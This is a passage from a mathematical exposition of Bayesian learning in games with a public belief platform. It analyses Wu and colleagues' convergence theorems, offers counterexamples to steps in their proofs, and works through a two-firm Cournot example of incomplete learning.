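| 5 | 1.03 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 1.03 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

During the first three stages, the players approach the equilibrium for the old belief, where each plays 0.20. After the update, they move toward 0.34. Each round of best responses reduces the distance to the current equilibrium to a quarter of its previous value.

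### How players may change their strategies

Wu and colleagues prove their results for any adjustment rule F that meets three assumptions, where F(θ, q) is the set of strategy profiles that players might move to from q when the published belief is θ. They give two kinds of examples.

In the best-response rules, players respond to the others' current strategies, either all at once, in turn, or with inertia.

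In the no-regret rule, players follow the slope of their expected payoff instead. Each player keeps a running score, adds the slope multiplied by a step size, and plays the feasible strategy closest to the score. In the investment game, the slope for player 1 is E[s] − 4q₁ + q₂. With a step size of 0.1, player 1 would go from 0.25 to 0.27 at stage 4, while the best response is 0.31. The rule is called no-regret because, over a long time, a player does about as well on average as with the best single strategy in hindsight. The slope depends on the platform's belief, so while the belief is wrong, players follow the wrong slope.

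The most demanding assumption is that, for any fixed belief θ, the rule leads from any starting profile to an equilibrium of G(θ). Whether it holds depends on the rule as well as the game. *Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Best Response Dynamics* (Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar, 2021) gives an example with two drivers and two identical roads. If both drivers start on the same road and respond at the same time, they both switch to the other road, then back again, and repeat this forever. If they take turns, one switches and the other stays, which is an equilibrium.

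Several classes of games from the literature on learning with known payoffs qualify. In a *potential game*, when one player changes strategy, a single function of the strategy profile changes by exactly the change in that player's payoff. In a *supermodular* game, a player gains more from raising a strategy when the others have raised theirs, as with the two investors. A game is *dominance solvable* if only one profile is left after repeatedly deleting strategies that are inferior whatever the others do. In a *strictly concave* game, roughly, each player's payoff curves downward enough in their own strategy to outweigh the players' effects on one another.

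| Rule | Games in which it settles under every static belief |
|---|---|
| Everyone best-responds at once | Quantity competition between two firms; supermodular games that are also dominance solvable |
| Players best-respond in turn | Potential games |
| Best response with inertia | Potential, supermodular and dominance-solvable games; zero-sum games in which each player's payoff is concave in that player's own strategy |
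| No-regret | Concave potential games; strictly concave games |

The second assumption is that F is *upper hemicontinuous*, a one-sided form of continuity for rules that may allow several answers. If beliefs, strategies and the players' moves all approach limits, the rule must allow the limiting move at the limiting beliefs and strategies. The set of allowed moves may therefore suddenly grow at a point but may not suddenly lose members. A commuter's best response has this property. While the bridge is faster, it is the only best response. When the two routes tie, the ring road joins the set and the bridge stays in it. The rule "take the ring road if there is a tie" does not have the property, because the bridge drops out at the tie. Best responses are upper hemicontinuous whenever average payoffs are continuous, so this assumption admits the sharp best responses that the Lipschitz condition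 of Borkar's theorem excludes.

Third, each belief must have either a single equilibrium or several that are *isolated*, meaning that they lie at least some minimum distance apart. If there are several, the rule must also give a unique answer near each of them.

### Convergence and the rate at which wrong candidates disappear

Under these assumptions, Wu and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that the belief and the strategies converge with probability 1 to a fixed point (θ̄, q̄). The strategies q̄ are an equilibrium of G(θ̄), and every candidate that still has positive probability gives the same payoff distribution at q̄ as the true parameter. The 2021 version compares this fixed point to *self-confirming equilibrium*, a concept from 1993 in which players are right about everything they observe but may be wrong about situations that never arise.

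The theorem also gives the speed at which the other candidates lose their probability. If D(q̄, s) is the KL divergence of candidate s from the truth at the limiting strategies, then, with probability 1,

(1/k) · log θₖ(s) → −D(q̄, s),

where θₖ is the belief at stage k. In the investment game, with the variances from the 2020 version, D is 0.245 for s = 0 and 0.147 for s = 2. The probability of a baseline return of 0 therefore falls tenfold about every 9 stages in the long run, and that of a return of 2 about every 16 stages. Both candidates are one unit from the truth, but large errors are less surprising under s = 2, because its noise is greater. If the true parameter can produce outcomes at q̄ that are impossible under s, such an outcome occurs sooner or later, and the probability of s is exactly zero from the next update on.

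### The proof

*Beliefs.* After a payoff y, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on a wrong candidate s against the true parameter s₀ by φ(y | q, s) / φ(y | q, s₀). The average of this factor, with y drawn under s₀, is

∫ φ(y | q, s₀) · [φ(y | q, s) / φ(y | q, s₀)] dy = ∫ φ(y | q, s) dy = 1.

The odds are thus a martingale for any strategies q, however the players arrived at them, provided the true parameter is among the candidates. A martingale that cannot go below zero converges with probability 1. Otherwise it would swing between two levels forever, and a gambler who bought at the lower level and sold at the higher one would make money on average from a fair game. If the odds on every wrong candidate converge to finite values, the belief converges too, and the true parameter keeps a positive probability. The same holds if the platform publishes the belief only at some stages, because the published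 beliefs are a subsequence of a convergent sequence.

*Strategies.* Let θ̄ be the limit of the beliefs. For a late stage K, Wu and colleagues construct a comparison sequence that copies the actual strategies up to K and then applies the rule F with the belief held at θ̄. Players could not follow this sequence, since θ̄ is not known at stage K, but the proof only needs it to exist. The actual belief is close to θ̄ after K, so over any fixed number of stages L, the gap between the actual and comparison strategies is small and vanishes as K grows. By the assumption about static beliefs, the comparison sequence approaches an equilibrium of G(θ̄). Suppose L stages are enough to bring it within a small distance of one. Starting a comparison at stage k − L then shows that the actual strategies at any late stage k are also near an equilibrium. The proof uses the same L for all starting profiles,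 which requires more than convergence from each profile separately.

This argument is sound if F always gives a single answer, since upper hemicontinuity is then ordinary continuity. If F allows several answers, the argument has a gap near ties. When the two roads are almost equally good, the ring road can be the only best response under the actual belief while the bridge is the only one under θ̄, however close the two beliefs are. In that case, the actual and comparison strategies move apart immediately.

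A different argument closes this gap. Suppose the actual strategies were at least ε from every equilibrium at infinitely many stages, and consider the L + 1 profiles ending at each of those stages. The strategy sets are closed and bounded, so a subsequence of these stretches converges, profile by profile. By upper hemicontinuity, the limit is a possible course of play under θ̄. With L chosen as before, such a course must end less than ε from an equilibrium, but the limit's last profile is at least ε from every equilibrium, which is a contradiction.

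It remains to show that the strategies do not keep moving between equilibria. Once the belief is close to θ̄ and the strategies are close to an equilibrium, the next profile is close to the same equilibrium, so the strategies cannot jump from one isolated equilibrium to another infinitely often.

*The rate.* The log odds on s are a sum with one term per stage. The distribution of the terms changes with the strategies, so the ordinary law of large numbers does not apply directly. The 2020 version pairs each term with the value at the same percentile of the distribution that holds at q̄. These paired values are independent and identically distributed, so their average converges to −D(q̄, s). The difference between a term and its paired value tends to zero as the strategies approach q̄, so the terms have the same long-run average.

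### No separation of speeds

The differential-equation method needs the belief to move slowly so that the strategies have time to reach λ(y). Here the martingale property implies that the belief converges, without using any result about the strategies. The belief eventually becomes nearly static relative to the strategies, but this follows from Bayes' rule and requires no condition on the speeds. In the investment game, the players would still end at 1/3 even if they adjusted much more slowly than the belief.

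The strategies also do not need shrinking steps to average out noise, because noise reaches them only through the belief, which settles. Players can therefore jump to a full best response at every stage, as in the table of investments.

The 2020 version used stochastic approximation for best responses with inertia, but not with two timescales. Wu and colleagues wrote each strategy update as the update players would make under θ̄ plus an error that vanishes as the belief converges. In the limit, the strategies follow a *differential inclusion* in which the belief is constant. A differential inclusion is like a differential equation, except that it may allow several directions of movement at a point. Players could have different step sizes, and the method covered potential games and dominance-solvable games.

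The martingale argument does not determine the limit of the beliefs. In Borkar's theorem, the slow equation has a single rest point y*, and the belief converges to it. With Bayes' rule, the limit may depend on chance, as it did for the commuters who gave up the bridge after one misleading reading. The argument also requires the platform to apply Bayes' rule with the correct noise distribution. If it uses the wrong one, the average factor is generally no longer 1, and the convergence of beliefs would need another proof.

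### Which fixed points are stable

Wu and colleagues call a belief and its equilibria *globally stable* if learning leads there with probability 1 from every starting point. Their Proposition 1 shows that the following statements are equivalent:

- A globally stable belief exists.
- For every belief other than certainty of the truth, and every equilibrium under that belief, the payoffs would expose at least one of the candidates that the belief still allows.
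- Every fixed point is a complete-information fixed point.

If there is another fixed point, players who start there stay there, so no fixed point can be globally stable. If there is no other fixed point, then by Theorem 1 the belief can converge to only one value.

The investment game satisfies all three conditions. The candidates predict different returns at every level of investment, so the returns at any equilibrium distinguish the true candidate from the others, and the belief ends at s = 1 with both players investing 1/3. The players may invest 1/3 long before the belief settles there, because a belief that gives each candidate a probability of one third also has E[s] = 1 and so the same equilibrium. That belief is not a fixed point, because the returns keep changing it.

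When there are several fixed points, a weaker property matters. A belief and its equilibria are *locally stable* if, for any probability below 1, learning that starts close enough to them ends close to them with at least that probability. Theorem 2 gives two sufficient conditions:

- *Local consistency.* All candidates with positive probability predict the true distribution of payoffs at the equilibria and also at all nearby strategies.
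- *Local invariance.* If the belief is close to θ̄, the adjustment rule does not lead from the neighbourhood of the equilibria to a point outside it.

A small disturbance to the belief can give some probability to candidates that have none under θ̄, or change the relative probabilities of the others. Local consistency prevents the second kind of change from growing, because nearby play yields no evidence for one of those other candidates over another. For the candidates with zero probability under θ̄, the proof uses the gambler's argument again, in the form of Doob's upcrossing inequality. If the odds on a wrong candidate start below a, the expected number of times they rise from below a to above b is at most a/(b − a). With a = 0.001 and b = 0.1, the probability of any such rise is at most about 1%.

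Proposition 2 states that every complete-information fixed point is locally stable. A belief that puts probability 1 on the truth predicts payoffs correctly for all strategies, so the neighbourhood can be the entire strategy set, which play cannot leave under any rule. In the town, if the initial probability of the bad signal timing is 1% instead of one half, the martingale bound on the probability that the belief ever reaches 3/4 falls from 1/3 to about 0.3%.

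The empty bridge is not locally consistent. Suppose the belief in the bad timing is 0.9 and a few drivers cross by mistake. A typical reading then lowers the belief to 0.55, which makes the bridge attractive again. Wu and colleagues make the general point for games with finitely many actions. In these games, every neighbourhood of a fixed point contains mixed strategies that use all actions. So if, for each wrong candidate, the payoffs of some action profile reveal that it is wrong, only complete-information fixed points can be locally consistent. The conditions of Theorem 2 are only sufficient, though, so a fixed point that fails them may still be stable. A trap can also last as long as nobody makes a mistake.

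### Playing correctly with an incomplete belief

Learning is *complete* if the players end up in an equilibrium of the true game, even if the belief does not identify the true parameter. By Proposition 3, learning is complete if the fixed point is locally consistent and each player's payoff is concave in that player's own strategy for every candidate that is still possible. Local consistency makes the expected payoff equal to the true payoff for all small deviations, so a best response under the belief is a local maximum of the true payoff. Every local maximum of a concave function is also global, so no larger deviation improves the payoff either.

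A zero-sum game illustrates this. Two players choose numbers between 0 and 6, and player 2 pays player 1, on average,

v(q, s) = (max(|q₁ − q₂|, s) − s)² − 2q₁² + ½(q₂ − 2)².

The first term rewards player 1 if the two numbers are more than s apart. The candidates for s are 1, 3 and 5, and the truth is 3. Player 1 does best with 0 whatever player 2 does, because of the cost 2q₁². Player 2 would like to choose 2 but avoids being too far from player 1, and in equilibrium chooses

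q₂ = (2 + 2θ(1)) / (1 + 2θ(1)),

where θ(1) is the probability of s = 1.

If all three candidates are equally likely, player 2 chooses 1.6. The average payment is then 0.44 if s = 1 and 0.08 if s is 3 or 5, so the payoffs are evidence against s = 1. As the probability of s = 1 falls, player 2 moves towards 2, where the average payment is 1 if s = 1 and 0 otherwise. With normal noise of variance 1, the KL divergence between the two payoff distributions rises from 0.065 to 0.5, so evidence accumulates nearly eight times as fast as at the start.

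Near (0, 2) the players are only 2 apart, so the payoffs cannot be used to tell 3 from 5. Every belief with θ(1) = 0 is therefore a fixed point, and the final proportions of 3 and 5 depend on the initial belief and on any early stages in which the players were more than 3 apart. No belief is globally stable, but the players always end at (0, 2), the equilibrium of the true game.

Each of these fixed points is also locally stable. Wu and colleagues give a radius of 6 for the neighbourhood in Theorem 2. This is too large, because at (0, 6) the average payment is 17 if s = 3 and 9 if s = 5. A radius of 1 works, since the players are then always less than 3 apart.

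The 2021 version of the game lacked the last term, ½(q₂ − 2)². Player 2 was therefore indifferent between all numbers up to the smallest candidate still possible, and could move among them forever while always playing a best response. The published version includes this term, which makes the equilibrium unique, and assumes that equilibria are isolated.

If a fixed point is not locally consistent but payoffs are concave, Wu and colleagues recommend *local exploration*, in which players randomly try strategies close to the ones they have settled on. This rules out any candidate that is correct only at the fixed point, and learning continues until it reaches a locally consistent belief, whose equilibrium is that of the true game. Without concavity, players may have to try strategies far from their current ones. Whether they would do so voluntarily is an open question, because the player who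 experiments bears any loss in payoff while the platform shares the information with everyone.

### Publishing a single estimate

Many platforms publish one number rather than a probability for each candidate. The 2021 version lets s take any value in a bounded continuous set. The platform publishes the *maximum a posteriori* estimate, the value with the highest probability density after Bayes' rule. Players treat this estimate as the true s and play the corresponding game. Wu and colleagues state that the estimate converges to a parameter that predicts the payoffs correctly at the limiting strategies, and that these strategies are an equilibrium for that parameter.

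They present this as a direct extension of Theorem 1, but it seems to need some additional argument. The odds on any one value against the true one are still a martingale, but the maximum can now move among infinitely many values.

If payoffs are linear in the strategies and the noise is normal, the platform can use ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of squared prediction errors. In the investment game, if all candidates have the same noise variance and any baseline return is allowed, least squares is a running average of the difference between the return and the total investment. Its step size is 1/n, regardless of what the players do.

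The general linear case is harder because the slope may also be unknown. Two different lines can meet at one point but not over a whole interval, so a wrong estimate may fit the data at the limiting strategies but cannot fit it at every nearby strategy. The complete-information fixed point is therefore the only locally consistent one.

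## The same platform when belief updates become rare

Theorem 1 lets the platform publish a new belief every morning or once a month, as long as each wait is finite. In a 2021 remark, Wu and colleagues also considered waits that grow without limit, which they call learning with two timescales. In the preprint of their 2025 paper the remark became Proposition 4. Write kₜ for the stage of the t-th update. If kₜ₊₁ − kₜ tends to infinity with probability 1, and strategies settle at an equilibrium under every static belief, the proposition makes two claims:

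- Beliefs and strategies converge with probability 1 to a fixed point, as in Theorem 1.
- A fixed point that satisfies local consistency and local invariance is locally stable, as in Theorem 2.

Wu and colleagues point out that the result no longer needs upper hemicontinuity, the continuity condition on the players' adjustment rule. That would be a gain, because habits often have thresholds and fixed ways of breaking ties. The formal statement also omits the condition that equilibria be isolated.

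Between two updates the published belief θ is fixed, so strategies move towards an equilibrium of G(θ), and the lengthening waits give them time to reach it. By the martingale argument, the published beliefs converge under any update schedule. When payoffs are continuous, equilibria for beliefs near the limit θ̄ are near equilibria for θ̄, so the strategies approach an equilibrium of G(θ̄). Each update then uses data from play near equilibrium, and these data eliminate every candidate that mispredicts payoffs there.

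In the investment game this works very well, since ten rounds of best responses divide the distance to equilibrium by about a million.

### Few large updates instead of many small ones

Borkar's scheme also gives strategies time to settle, but it does so by giving each new observation less weight than the one before, whereas the platform applies every observation at full weight, but later. Wu and colleagues do not cite Borkar's theorem.

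For example, suppose two shops each choose what share q of the day to open. A shop earns s − (q − ½)² plus noise, where s is the general level of trade. The possible values of s are 0 and 2, and the true value is 2. The noise is normal with variance 2 and is the same for both shops. Opening for half the day is best whatever s is and whatever the other shop does, so the equilibrium is the same for all beliefs. The shops can still learn s from their payoffs, because the KL divergence between the payoff distributions under the two values is 2² / (2 · 2) = 1 per stage.

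Suppose the belief starts at even odds and the platform updates at stages 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. On average, the log odds on s = 0 fall by 1 at the first update, then by 3, 5 and 7, so the updates grow on this scale. The changes in the probability of s = 0 soon shrink, but only because that probability is already close to zero. Ignoring noise, it is about one in ten million after 16 stages.

Compare a belief with a small step size. Bervoets, Faure and Renou study a "conservative Bayesian", a single agent whose new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and the full Bayesian update. The weight γ on the update may depend on the number of observations. With γ = 1/n at stage n, this is a slow recursion of Borkar's type. Near certainty, the average movement of the probability θ of the false candidate is at most

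γ · (e² − 1) · θ²

downwards in the shops' game. The differential equation for this movement leaves θ above 1% after a million stages.

The gap between one in ten million after 16 stages and one in a hundred after a million comes from how the two updating rules combine payoffs. Under Bayes' rule, each payoff multiplies the odds on the false candidate by a factor that is typically well below 1 but averages exactly 1, because the odds are a martingale. Full Bayesian updating multiplies these factors together, so the odds depend on the typical factor and fall quickly. Small steps come close to adding the factors, which makes the average matter instead, and an average of 1 leaves the odds almost unchanged.

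Rare updates thus keep the speed of Bayesian learning. But the condition that the waits between belief updates tend to infinity doesn't account for how long the strategies need to adjust, whereas Borkar's condition that b(n)/a(n) tends to zero compares the speed of the beliefs with that of the strategies.

### A rule that slows down as doubt disappears

The following counterexample, constructed here to test the argument, uses the two shops. Each owner changes opening hours by the rule

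q ← q + c · (½ − q),

where c is the published probability of s = 0 as long as that is positive, and c = 1 when it is zero. The owners can follow this rule without knowing which candidate is false. One can think of them as people who reconsider their habits only while in doubt, and who work out the best hours once and for all if the platform ever declares the matter closed.

Under any static belief, the rule leads to the equilibrium. If c is positive, the distance from ½ shrinks by the factor 1 − c at every stage. If the probability is zero, the owners go to ½ at once. Updates occur at stages 0, 1, 4, 9 and so on, so the waits between them tend to infinity. All the conditions of Proposition 4 therefore hold.

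If we ignore the noise, the odds of the false candidate to the true one are e^(−k) at stage k, so the platform publishes a probability of 1/(1 + e^k) for s = 0.

| Stage of update | Probability of s = 0 | Stages until the next update | Share of the initial distance left by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.269 | 3 | 19.5% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 5 | 17.8% |
| 9 | 0.00012 | 7 | 17.8% |
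| 16 | 0.0000001 | 9 | 17.8% |

The share of the initial gap that remains is the product 0.5 · 0.731³ · 0.982⁵ · 0.9999⁷ · …, which converges to about 18%. Shops that start closed therefore settle at opening for about 41% of the day, though 50% is optimal under every belief. The belief converges to the truth, but the limiting strategies are not an equilibrium under that belief, so the two together are not a fixed point.

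The result still fails with noise. The infinite product is positive whenever the sum of the waits, each multiplied by its value of c, is finite. With noise, the probability of s = 0 still falls roughly like e^(−k), so this sum is finite with probability 1, and a random positive share of the distance never disappears.

The error in the argument is the claim that strategies converge between two updates. Each wait is finite, and convergence is a property of an infinite sequence. The assumption about static beliefs guarantees that strategies eventually come close to equilibrium for each fixed belief, but it does not bound how the required time grows as the belief changes. Here that time grows like 1/c, which is roughly e^k, while the waits grow like the square root of k.

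Assuming upper hemicontinuity would have excluded the rule, because the owners' move shrinks to zero as the probability of s = 0 tends to zero, but when that probability is exactly zero they jump to ½. Borkar's conditions also exclude it, because the function h that gives the strategies' direction has the same jump.

A variant of this example is a counterexample to the claim about local stability. In it, an owner who opens for less than half the day first jumps to opening all day, then follows the rule above. Under any static belief, play still ends at ½. But if hours start slightly below ½ and the belief gives s = 0 a probability of one in a million, the owners jump to opening all day and then move back by only a millionth of the distance to ½ per stage, and by less after each update. They will almost certainly remain near 1. Opening for half the day with certainty of the truth satisfies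 local consistency and local invariance, as every complete-information fixed point does, yet a tiny disturbance moves play far away.

### Waiting for players who average over the past

Best response with inertia also fails to settle between updates if the weight on the best response at stage k is 1/k, though its final outcome is correct. Wu and colleagues note that this weight turns the rule into fictitious play in games with finitely many actions. The shops' best response is always ½, and with this weight their distance from it at stage n is inversely proportional to n. Between the updates at stages 10,000 and 10,201, they therefore close only 2% of the remaining gap.

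The shops still reach ½ in the long run, because the small reductions together shrink the gap to zero. But they don't reach equilibrium and produce equilibrium data before each new belief arrives. In a game where the best response depends on the belief, their strategies would lag behind as an average of responses to many past beliefs. If the platform updated at stages 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, they would close half the gap to equilibrium before each new update. To close nearly all of it, the ratio kₜ₊₁/kₜ has to tend to infinity, as it does if the platform updates at the factorials 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on.

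### One settling time for all starting strategies

Theorem 1 keeps upper hemicontinuity, so the first shop example does not apply to it, but a related step in its proof is not justified. For a given tolerance ε and the limiting belief θ̄, let L(q) be the number of stages after which play that starts at q stays within ε/2 of the equilibrium set. In the preprint, Wu and colleagues take the maximum of L(q) over all starting profiles and state that it is finite because the strategy set is closed and bounded. But a function can be finite at every point of a closed and bounded set and still have no upper bound. One example is the function on [0, 1] that equals 1/x for x > 0 and 0 at x = 0.

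In an ordinary coordination game, also constructed here, two players choose numbers between −1 and 1, and each earns q₁q₂ plus an unknown baseline. The game has three isolated equilibria, (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). At each stage both players move by a tenth of the slope of their payoff, so q₁ becomes q₁ + 0.1q₂ and q₂ becomes q₂ + 0.1q₁, within the permitted range. Play always converges to one of the equilibria. From (0.01, 0.01), each number grows by 10% per stage and play takes 49 stages to reach (1, 1). If both numbers start at one millionth, it takes 145. The time becomes arbitrarily long as the starting point gets closer to zero, so no single L works for all starting points.

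The conclusion of Theorem 1 still holds in this game, but for a different reason. The product q₁q₂ rises at every stage until play reaches an equilibrium, so players who leave the neighbourhood of (0, 0) for a corner do not return. Once the belief has almost stopped changing, the remaining disturbances are too small to push them back.

Can the conclusion itself fail? It can if a path leads away from an equilibrium and returns to it. Let a single player choose a point in a round disc, with the best point on the rim. Let φ be the angle by which the player's point on the rim is past the best point, in the direction of travel. At each stage the player changes φ so that

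cot(φ/2) falls by 1.

A player who starts 0.01 radians past the best point takes about 200 stages to reach the far side of the disc, then approaches the best point from behind. A player who starts 0.001 radians past it takes about 2,000 stages to reach the far side. A parabolic Möbius transformation extends the rule continuously to the interior of the disc, where every path also ends at the best point. The rule is continuous, the equilibrium is unique, and play settles under every static belief, so all the assumptions of Theorem 1 hold.

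Suppose now that the equilibrium depends on the belief, and that the platform updates the belief at stages 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. After the t-th update, the best point is at an angle of 1/t on the rim, so it moves backwards and converges. It can move this slowly even though the belief converges exponentially, if the payoff is extremely flat near its peak. At the eleventh update the best point moves back by 1/10 − 1/11, or 0.009 radians. The player had come within about 0.003 radians of it from behind, and is now slightly past it. The rule therefore sends the player all the way round again, which takes a few hundred of the 2,048 stages before the twelfth update. The same thing happens after every later update, so the strategies never converge, even though the beliefs and the equilibria do.

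The game is artificial, and no one would adjust a strategy in this way. But Theorem 1 covers any rule that meets its assumptions, so the theorem needs another assumption.

These objections concern the proofs in the preprint. The journal version may word the proofs differently. The journal's page for the paper by Wu and colleagues carried no correction notice in June 2026.

### When compactness is enough

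The missing condition is stability in the ordinary sense, meaning that play starting close enough to the equilibrium set stays close to it. With stability and upper hemicontinuity, a closed and bounded strategy set does give a common settling time.

To prove this, we choose a neighbourhood U of the equilibrium set from which play never gets further than ε away. If there were arbitrarily long stretches of play outside U, some sequence of them would converge stage by stage, because the strategy set is closed and bounded. By upper hemicontinuity, the limit would be an infinite path of play that never enters U, which contradicts convergence under a static belief. So there is a number N such that every path enters U within N stages and then stays within ε of an equilibrium.

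In the coordination game, (0, 0) is not stable. The unique equilibrium in the disc is not stable either, since a player slightly past it goes all the way round. Borkar's theorem avoids this problem by requiring the rest point λ(y) to be stable as well as attracting.

Contraction is an easy way to get stability, and it gives an explicit settling time. In their 2021 paper, Wu and colleagues use it for the investment game, where the contraction factor is 1/4. Investments lie between 0 and 1, so five rounds bring each player within 0.001 of equilibrium from any start and under any belief. Theorem 1 and Proposition 4 both hold in this game.

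### Two repairs

One repair is to restore upper hemicontinuity and add *uniform attraction*, meaning that under the limiting belief, for every ε there is an L such that play from any starting profile stays within ε of equilibrium after L stages. The proof of Theorem 1 then works if we take limits of whole stretches of play.

Both conditions are necessary for this argument. The shops have uniform attraction at the limiting belief, since owners who are certain move to ½ in one stage, but their rule is not continuous. The player in the disc has a continuous rule but no common settling time. When both hold, the length of the waits does not matter, and the platform can just as well update at every stage.

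Uniform attraction is too strong a condition for games like the coordination game, which have several equilibria, including an unstable one. We can instead require that single equilibria be the only internally chain transitive sets under the limiting belief. This means that no path leaving an equilibrium may lead back to it, even with the help of arbitrarily small jumps. If the equilibria are also isolated, the strategies then converge to one of them. The disc violates this condition because its entire rim is internally chain transitive, since one tiny jump past the best point completes the circle.

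The other repair keeps discontinuous rules and lengthens the waits between belief updates. Let T(θ, ε) be the number of stages that play needs, from any starting profile, to come within ε of the equilibria of G(θ) and stay there. For every ε, the wait after the t-th update must eventually exceed any fixed multiple of T(θₜ, ε), where θₜ is the belief published at that update. Strategies are then close to equilibrium at the end of each wait, and a growing share of the data comes from such play, as Wu and colleagues' argument requires.

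This repair can require very long waits. Suppose that, in the shops' game without noise, the platform waits only until the distance from ½ has fallen to a hundredth of what it was at the last update. The first wait lasts 7 stages and the second 5,053. By then the probability of s = 0 is about e^(−5060), and the number of stages in the third wait has about 2,200 digits.

It also gives a weaker result than Proposition 4 states. Without continuity, play may stay away from equilibrium for a long time after each belief update, so strategies are near equilibrium at most stages but not necessarily at all late ones. If there are several equilibria, play may also keep switching between them. For example, a shop could earn the most by opening either all day or not at all, with equal profit from both, and its owner could decide by whether the first non-zero digit of the published probability is even.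 The owner settles immediately after every update, but as the probability falls towards zero, the digit keeps switching between odd and even, so the decision keeps changing. Full convergence needs an additional assumption, such as that the equilibrium is unique and that players who are near it when the belief changes slightly remain near it.

A platform need not know T in advance. It observes the strategies and can compute the equilibria for the belief it has published, and the model allows update stages to be random. It can therefore wait to update until play is within some tolerance of equilibrium, and reduce the tolerance each time. Every wait ends because play converges under each static belief. The beliefs still converge, as they do under any schedule. For the shops, this rule brings the opening hours to one half of the day, but the third update would not come within any shopkeeper's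 lifetime.

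## Two firms and two possible demand curves

Even when strategies settle quickly, the timing of belief updates can decide which fixed point the players reach. Wu and colleagues give the example of a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on their total output. If the platform updates the belief after every stage, the firms often never learn which of two demand curves is right. If the waits between updates grow without limit, they always learn which is right.

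### A market with two fixed points

Two identical firms have no production costs. When their total output is Q, the price is α − βQ plus noise, where (α, β) is either (2, 1) or (4, 3). The true pair is (2, 1). Let w be the probability that the public belief gives to the truth. The firms then expect a price of (4 − 2w) − (3 − 2w)Q, and in equilibrium each of them produces

(4 − 2w) / (3(3 − 2w)).

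Each round of best responses halves the distance to this equilibrium, so the firms settle quickly under any belief.

The next table shows equilibrium play for several beliefs. The last column gives the per-stage KL divergence between the two curves, for normal noise with variance 1.

| Belief w in the truth | Output per firm | Average price | Price predicted by the false curve | KL divergence per stage |
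|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 1.11 | 1.33 | 0.025 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 0.0018 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.0027 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.222 |

The more the firms believe in the steep curve (4, 3), the less they produce. The two curves cross at Q = 1, where both give a price of 1, and the firms produce this total when w = 1/2. Prices then fit both curves equally well, so the belief does not change. The game therefore has two fixed points, w = 1 with an output of 2/3 each and w = 1/2 with an output of 1/2 each. When a belief stops at a point like the second one, economists call this *incomplete learning*.

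At the wrong fixed point, each firm earns 0.5 per stage, compared with 0.44 in the equilibrium of the true game, because the firms' total output of 1 is what a monopolist who knew the true curve would produce. Customers pay a price of 1 instead of 0.67. The outcome is not a stable cartel, because a firm that knew the true curve would produce 0.75 and earn 0.56 for as long as the other stayed at 0.5.

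### Updating after every stage

Wu and colleagues' convergence theorem implies that learning ends at one of the two fixed points, but they do not calculate how often it ends at each. The following calculations are new. They assume that the noise is normal with variance 1 and that the firms play the equilibrium for the current belief at every stage.

The average prices under the two curves differ by 2 − 2Q. Inserting the equilibrium output gives the KL divergence per stage:

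D = 2(2w − 1)² / (9 − 6w)².

The odds on the false curve, (1 − w)/w, are 0 when the firms know the truth and 1 at the wrong fixed point. These odds are a martingale, as in every game where the platform applies Bayes' rule.

Suppose the firms start with w = 0.6, so that the odds are 2/3. A single price can carry the belief across 1/2 only if it is about five standard deviations from its average, which happens less than once in three million stages, so we can treat 1/2 as a barrier. The odds then stay between 0 and 1, converge to one of these two values, and keep an average of 2/3, so they must end at 1 with probability 2/3. In general, firms that start with w above 1/2 end at the wrong fixed point with probability of about (1 − w)/w, which is 11% when w starts at 0.9.

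The outcome is worse if w starts below 1/2, where the firms lean towards the false curve. The odds are then above 1 and practically cannot fall below it, so they cannot converge to 0. They still converge, and the only limit left is 1. The firms therefore almost always end at w = 1/2, where they consider both curves equally likely.

The cause is the effect of the belief on the firms' output. To see how it works near the wrong fixed point, let L be the logarithm of the odds on the false curve. L is zero at w = 1/2, negative when the firms favour the truth, and positive when they favour the false curve. For small L, the average prices under the two curves differ by about L/6, and one stage changes L to about

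L(1 + Z/6),

where Z is a standard normal variable. Each price thus changes L by a certain percentage. If L rises by a sixth and then falls by a sixth, it is left with 35/36 of its initial size. Over many stages such losses add up, and L typically halves about every 48 stages. As L shrinks, the firms' total output approaches 1 and the prices reveal less and less.

This attraction makes the wrong fixed point locally stable in Wu and colleagues' sense. Firms that start at w = 0.501 end at it with probability 99.6%, and firms that start slightly below 1/2 almost certainly do. Wu and colleagues point out that the fixed point fails local consistency, since any small change in output makes the curves distinguishable again. But a single small disturbance gives the firms only a little information for a stage or so, and then they drift back.

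A large initial disturbance can help the firms learn the truth. In the 2020 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues show two simulated runs that start with w = 0.1, one of which reaches the truth. Reaching it would be almost impossible if the firms played the equilibrium from the start, but here each firm initially produces 0.25, well below the equilibrium, and the noise has variance 0.5. At that output, the true curve predicts a price of 1.5 and the false curve predicts 2.5. After the first price alone, the belief is above 1/2 with a probability of about 20%. Some of these runs later drift back to 1/2, so the overall chance of learning the truth is about 9%.

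### Longer waits between updates

Now let the platform update after every n stages, using all n prices. Outputs do not change in between, so all prices in a batch are equally informative. The evidence grows in proportion to n and its random variation in proportion to √n. For small L, the next value of L is about

L(1 + sZ), where s = √n/6.

Each update therefore multiplies the size of L by |1 + sZ|. If the average of ln |1 + sZ| is negative, L tends to zero with high probability from any starting point close enough to zero. If the average is positive, L moves away from zero in the long run.

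| Stages per update | Chance that an update carries the belief across 1/2 | Typical factor for the size of L per update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one in a billion | 0.986 |
| 10 | 3% | 0.83 |
| 36 | 16% | 0.81 |
| 87 | 26% | 0.999 |
| 100 | 27% | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 42% | 2.8 |

At first, longer waits strengthen the attraction per update, because equal percentage increases and decreases in the distance from 1/2 shrink it overall, and larger ones shrink it more. Once s exceeds about 1, longer waits weaken the attraction, because many updates overshoot 1/2 and land further away on the other side. The two effects balance at s² = 2.42, or n of about 87, so the wrong fixed point attracts with up to 87 stages per update and repels with 88 or more.

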